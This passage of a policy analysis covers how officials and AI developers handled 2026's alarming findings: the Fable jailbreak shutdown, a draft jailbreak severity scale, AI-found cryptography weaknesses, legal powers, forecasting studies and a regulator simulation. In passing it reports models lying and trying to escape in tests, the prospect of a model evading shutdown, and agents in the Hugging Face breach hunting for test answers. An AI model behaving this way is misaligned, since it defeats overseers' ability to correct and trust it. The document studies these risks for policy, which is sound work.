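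The shutdown may also affect what companies tell officials. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI labs might become less open with the government. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Anthropic, however, opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks and promised the government earlier access to its models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel for letting researchers publish their findings and alert other affected companies, but notes that it does not pay them and excludes biological and chemical jailbreaks. Most labs do not accept jailbreak reports through their disclosure programmes.

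### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
2. Breadth: how many kinds of attack it works for.
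3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Reviewers can raise the final level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it.

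Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's technique also provided no capability gain, so the jailbreak that took Fable offline would be rated CJS-0. That rating may be right, but it depends heavily on the capability gain criterion and on who scores it. "Fix this code" would probably score high on discoverability, since anyone might make such an ordinary request. An official who worried most about how many people could use a jailbreak would rate it differently.

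Measuring danger against existing tools can also hide gradual increases. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, and companies compare its jailbreaks with what the previous generation already offers the public, every jailbreak could score low while the total danger kept growing. NASA loosened its standards for O-rings in a similar way, one flight at a time. Reviewers could guard against this by also recording what an attacker can do in absolute terms.

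CNAS proposed its own four criteria for judging a jailbreak: how universal it is, whether it works in long autonomous tasks as well as single answers, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain it. It also wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and match the response to the severity, with options ranging from a patch to identity checks to withdrawing the model. Anthropic's draft has much less detail about what a government should do at each level. A shared scale would have given officials and Amodei a specific score to debate on June 12, but without agreed responses they could still have agreed on the score and disagreed about whether to shut down the model.

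### The cryptography findings

Later in 2026, AI developers brought the government a more serious finding about their own models. Cryptography relies on very hard mathematical problems to protect data such as bank transfers and passwords. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

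The US government was the first to hear about the possible threat to encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private conversations began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

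*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times' account that the NSA asked the two companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request, and VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the agency was considering security clearances for sensitive research and limits on what commercial users could do with AI in this area.

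On December 2, the NSA publicly urged organisations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies supported the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced an unrelated theoretical attack on the newer standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. On December 5, the companies and the government issued coordinated statements to calm people.

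In June, a third party's warning led to a public order within about a day. The cryptography findings led to months of private discussion and then a call for voluntary upgrades. Several differences help explain the slower and milder response. The companies were reporting weaknesses that their own models had found, so nobody suspected them of playing the problem down. Two of them had found weaknesses separately, which is better evidence than several calls about one report. And withdrawing a product would not have fixed the cryptography, because the weaknesses had always been there.

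Officials also had a remedy ready, because the newer standards already existed. These use different mathematics, so organisations could replace the weak parts without knowing exactly what was wrong with them. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, a change expensive enough to suggest that they believed the warning.

It is less clear whether pausing the research would help. A pause would reduce the chance that someone steals a finished attack before organisations have upgraded. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, though they also had a commercial interest in continuing. Two labs found weaknesses within months of each other, which supports their argument, because a third lab in another country might do the same. But the companies restricted access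 to the findings and withheld their methods, which provides some of the benefit of a pause while letting defenders keep looking for weaknesses.

Secrecy gave the government time to prepare but left outsiders unable to check the warning. VandeHei also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He thinks this approach is smart and proactive. It may be, but outsiders can't tell which findings led to those decisions, how often the decisions were mistaken, or whether officials treated all companies alike.

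### Emergency powers and standing rules

The government could act within a day in June because it had a legal tool that needed little preparation. Just Security explains that export law lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for any activity the department finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had mainly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

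Lawyers doubt that this power applies to a jailbreak. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but noted that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter targeted the models themselves without specifying which controlled items they might produce. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

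Most of the standing rules depend on something other than an alarming test result.

| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US export letter | Commerce finds a possible link to weapons of mass destruction | An immediate licence requirement for one company |
| US executive order, June 2, 2026 | A developer chooses to share a model | Government access for up to 30 days before release |
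| Remote Access Security Act, passed by the House in January 2026 | Foreign remote access to controlled US technology | Export controls would apply |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025 | Training with more than a set amount of computing power | No release unless the developer takes part in federal testing |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, or serious concern after an official evaluation | A report in the first case, and possible restriction or recall in the second |
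| California's Senate Bill 53 | A critical safety incident | A report to the state, with fines for failing to make one |
| China's cyber emergency rules | A graded threat or incident | Rapid reporting and a response that grows with the grade |

The government acted against Fable ten days after the executive order was issued. The order asks agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release and choosing trusted partners for early access. An alarming result under this framework doesn't itself give officials the power to block a release. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has other tools if they don't follow the order's pathway. A voluntary scheme can therefore be close to compulsory in practice. One person familiar with the Fable controls called them a "de-facto licensing regime".

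Before the release, Anthropic notified the government several times of its plans for Fable, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company. Axios reports that Anthropic says it received explicit approval. A formal process would have left a record of what officials tested and what they agreed to.

The two bills would fill different gaps. The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether using an American system from abroad can count as an export, but it would not define a dangerous result. The older Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require testing by the Energy Department and set fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that release a model without complying. It would apply to models based on the computing power used to train them, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger.

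European law comes closest to linking an alarming finding to a government's power to act on it. Under the AI Act, an independent scientific panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model, and if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms.

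In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer in ways that increase the risk of catastrophe, and injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which is the closest the law comes to requiring them to report a worrying finding. The state can fine a company but cannot order it to withdraw a model.

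Neither of 2026's two alarming findings would clearly have counted as an incident under these reporting duties. Amazon's researchers harmed nobody, and the cryptographic weaknesses were mathematical results that no one is known to have exploited. The companies told officials anyway, but the duties would not have required a less willing developer to.

China's revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks that authorities should prepare for. The country's plan for cyber incidents grades warnings by colour from blue to red, and at the highest level staff must be on duty around the clock. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report larger cyber incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. China has therefore arranged in advance who should act and how fast, which the authorities around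 Armero had not done. But the grades are based on threats and damage to networks, so a developer can't use them to decide which score on a dangerous capability test should set off a warning.

### How officials differ from developers

Officials seem to have had a much lower threshold for acting than Anthropic, as the fifth prediction would suggest. The government lost little by ordering the shutdown, and it would have faced severe blame for an attack it had known how to prevent. Anthropic lost sales and customers' trust, and wanted proof that the jailbreak gave attackers something new. By the same reasoning, a company can be too lax and a government too cautious. The government still bore some of the loss, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in an industry it wanted to promote, and this may have encouraged it to settle.

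The fourth prediction was that people act sooner when an action is cheap, reversible and specified in advance. Shutting down Fable was reversible but expensive, and nobody had specified which finding should trigger it. It happened quickly because officials had the export letter available and would not bear the expense of using it. The move to new cryptography was specified in advance, but it is slow and expensive for the organisations that have to make it, so an urgent warning may not get them to finish soon.

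There is no sign that June's false alarm made officials less responsive to the cryptography findings. This is a weak test of the cry-wolf effect, because the later findings came from different messengers and concerned a different danger. The administration has also never conceded that the June alarm was false, and officials who don't believe it was false have no reason to discount later warnings.

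Officials did not treat harmless outcomes as evidence of safety either. They cited no damage from the foreign organisation's access to Mythos, but they took the access as a sign that Anthropic's controls were weak, and it made them readier to act when Amazon called. That matches the near-miss experiments. However, some of these officials already distrusted Anthropic, and they might be more forgiving of a near miss in their own programme, as NASA's managers were.

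## Surveys, forecasts and simulations of future responses

Researchers have tried to learn something about how people would respond to a finding more alarming than any so far, which the events of 2026 can't show. They have asked people what would change their minds and simulated the institutions that would have to act.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and two experts. The 11 concerned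 participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs by video to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They came to understand each other's arguments well, but few changed their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

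The participants also looked for possible events by 2030 that would shift their estimates. One of the strongest candidates was a dangerous capability evaluation. The question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
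| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe if testers make the finding | 1% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.1% | 23% |

The researchers asked participants for the first two numbers and calculated the third from the rule

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U|not C)

where U is the catastrophe and C is the finding. Take a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, gives the finding a 1% chance, and would raise the estimate to 1% if it came. If it doesn't come, this sceptic's estimate should fall only to 0.09%. The rule also limits how open to persuasion a sceptic can consistently be. Someone at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, since that alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%.

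A tenfold increase is a large response to one test result. It implies that the sceptics consider the finding about ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, which makes it slightly stronger evidence than the alarm in the earlier worked example. But they would still put the risk 25 times lower than the concerned group did. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would, averaged over the possible outcomes, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

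One reason may be that the two groups imagine different findings. People who expect AI to be dangerous may picture a model resisting a government's attempts to turn it off, while people who don't may assume that the model met the criteria only on a technicality. Testers could reduce this problem by agreeing with sceptics beforehand on exactly what a model would have to do, and under what conditions, for the result to count.

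The sceptics said that demonstrations would move them more than theoretical arguments. But they expected to learn most about the risk from whether superforecasters as a group changed their minds. The concerned group similarly gave great weight to whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Both groups may have been deferring to these people, or they may have sensibly assumed that trusted colleagues would only change their minds for a good reason. Either way, testers may need an alarming result to be examined and endorsed by people the sceptics already trust.

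Even deadly AI disasters might not settle the disagreement. The study included two versions of a question about AI causing two disasters, the second deadlier than the first. The sceptics' median estimate would rise to 0.3% in one version and 1.3% in the other. The concerned group's would rise from 23% to 37% in one version but fall to 17% in the other. Some of them may have expected the disasters to provoke a strong response that made the world safer. But the group had only 11 people, so a few unusual answers can move its median a long way.

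Even these small shifts in belief could still have a significant effect on policy. Under the cost-loss rule, people need to agree only that the risk is above the action threshold, which can be very low when the loss is human extinction. Several sceptics already considered a 1% risk high. One thought that policymakers should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". An evaluation that raised such a person's estimate from 0.1% to 1% could change which policies they supported, even though they would still not expect the danger to materialise.

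However, the participants were predicting their own future beliefs, and nobody has checked those predictions against their later beliefs. In the tornado surveys, people's stated intentions predicted their actions poorly, and forecasts of one's own opinions may be no better. The study also selected participants for their strong disagreement, not for running a company or government agency. The Hugging Face breach resembled the finding in some ways, but the agents were only looking for test answers, so a sceptic could reasonably decide that it didn't count. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether such events had changed their views.

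The participants' forecasts of government action differed almost as much as their forecasts of catastrophe. The median concerned participant saw an 80% chance that by 2030 the government would require testing before AI models were deployed, while the median sceptic saw a 10% chance. The concerned group put the chance of a six-month pause at 5%, and the sceptics put it at 3%. So far the US has only a voluntary testing framework, and the longest pauses developers have announced are weeks long.

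### A simulated regulator

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of six AI developers over 40 months. They wanted to know whether benchmarks should keep their questions secret, but the simulation also includes a regulator. In one mode, every organisation follows fixed rules. In the other, language models play the developers' strategy teams, the investors and the regulator, while the customers and the media still follow fixed rules.

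Each month the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. An evaluator publishes their test scores, incidents may occur, and the media reports on them. The regulator then sees the scores, market shares, headlines, company announcements and recent incidents, but not the models' true abilities or what the developers spend on safety. It can do nothing or choose one of six main interventions. The waiting times below apply when the regulator follows fixed rules, but a language model playing the regulator has to wait three months after any intervention.

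| Intervention | Wait before repeating it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request for voluntary commitments | 3 months | More public messaging about safety |
| Public advisory | 4 months | Cautious customers trust test scores less |
| Mandatory safety disclosure | 6 months | More safety messaging, and research is 5% less efficient |
| Audit | 8 months | Research is 15% less efficient for three months |
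| Sanction | 10 months | Less efficient research and 10% less funding |
| Emergency investigation | None | Immediate response to a critical incident |

In the run that Dave and colleagues describe in most detail, the leading developer had a critical incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in one month. The regulator ordered an audit five months later. This is weak evidence that regulators respond slowly to obvious warnings, because it comes from a single run and the compulsory gap between interventions may explain part of the delay. Under the fixed rules, a critical incident can trigger an investigation at once, so the speed of the response depends on which version of the regulator the researchers use.

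Removing the regulator had no consistent effect on market concentration, but removing incidents increased it. Without incidents, the leading developer finished with 78% to 82% of the market, compared with 59% to 74% in matching runs with incidents. The researchers chose how strongly customers react to an incident and how little an audit can do, so these results are not evidence that customers discipline developers better than regulators do.

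They also built in the assumption that caution makes incidents less likely. Early in a run, a developer with 40% of the market that spends 20% of its budget on safety has a 12.6% chance of an incident each month if it has had no serious incidents or sanctions. Doubling its safety spending lowers that chance to 7.2%, and a sanction cuts the chance by a further quarter. If sanctions made AI safer in a run, that result would largely follow from this assumption.

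The simulation's most important omission here is dangerous capability evaluations, which its developers never run. Nobody in it can discover that a model is dangerous before the model causes an incident, so the simulation can't show whether a regulator would act on such a discovery. Its audits are advisory and can't block a release, so it also couldn't have produced the US government's shutdown of Fable 5. Developers played by language models learn of an intervention only through its effects, so the prospect of one has little opportunity to deter them.

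Using language models makes the players more flexible but doesn't solve these problems. The simulated developers' attention to incidents depended on which model played them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned incidents in about 62% of its monthly plans, Claude Opus 4.6 in 33% and GPT-5.5 in 21%. In another test, the developers received news of a cheap, powerful open model. They repeated the story in their reasoning every time, but their spending moved in different directions across repeated runs. As with human surveys, what the players said about the news was a poor guide to what they did.

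Dave and colleagues write that their simulation "predicts no real market" and treat its results as hypotheses. The simulation could still help compare policies if someone added capability tests and a regulator able to delay a release. The researchers suggest studying whether audits make developers keep voluntary safety commitments, but have not done so.

### Would a dramatic warning change policy?

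Some people who worry about AI hope that a frightening but limited event, often called a warning shot, will persuade governments to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of the most advanced AI, give several reasons for doubting this in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

First, the warnings may never be clear. Models have already lied and tried to escape in tests, but only occasionally and in artificial settings, so people could dismiss this behaviour. Each later attempt may be slightly more competent and seem like nothing new. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, except that Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to survive the last step. They think a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy attempt that humans could stop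 and learn from.

A disaster that people survive would therefore probably involve a weaker AI, and they might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had used a jailbreak, developers could argue that a smarter model would have recognised it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could find the cause of a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable wiring fault and redesigned the spacecraft. They could do this because they understood every component. AI developers can't inspect a model this way, so they tend to retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

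Their historical examples are less convincing than this argument about engineering. They note that COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. But nobody has established that a leak caused the pandemic, so this example shows that people can ignore an ambiguous warning, but is weaker evidence about how they respond to a clear one. Their other example is the US invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, which Iraq had not carried out. But the US had also invaded Afghanistan, where the attackers' leaders were based, so part of the response was aimed at the source.

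The opposing argument is that a visible event persuades people whom arguments don't, as the sceptics in the forecasting study said of themselves. It also makes inaction harder for officials to defend. Dave and colleagues collected several examples from other industries to inform their simulation. In one, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi work the following year.

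A warning can work without a dramatic event. In 2007, a statistical review linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks, and US regulators put a prominent warning on its label. Avandia's share of Medicaid prescriptions for that class of drug in the Northeast fell from 56% to 19%. But doctors could switch patients to a similar drug, and California could suspend one company's permits without closing the car industry. Halting advanced AI would require much more from many more people. The researchers also picked these cases because the incidents had changed a market, so we can't tell from them how often that happens.

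The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. The Hugging Face breach led to OpenAI's first training pause, so a vivid event changed what a developer was willing to do. OpenAI at first treated the trouble as an ordinary security problem, which is the kind of misdiagnosis Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But it later found a flaw in how it had trained the agents, so developers can learn at least something about the causes of a failure.

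The government's response to Fable 5 was fast but poorly targeted. Neither response came close to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. The two sides could therefore agree on everything that happened in 2026 and still disagree about whether the warnings worked, because one side asks whether policy changed and the other asks whether it changed enough. No AI disaster has killed many people in 2026, so the year's events don't show how governments would respond to one.

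There is less disagreement that preparation matters. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor catastrophe could lead to a ban on superintelligence if politicians in several countries were ready to use the catastrophe for that purpose. They also cite Iraq as an example, because some officials had wanted to overthrow its government before the September 11 attacks gave them an excuse. In an emergency, people use whatever plan already exists, whether or not it fits, as the US government did when it used export controls to respond to a jailbreak.
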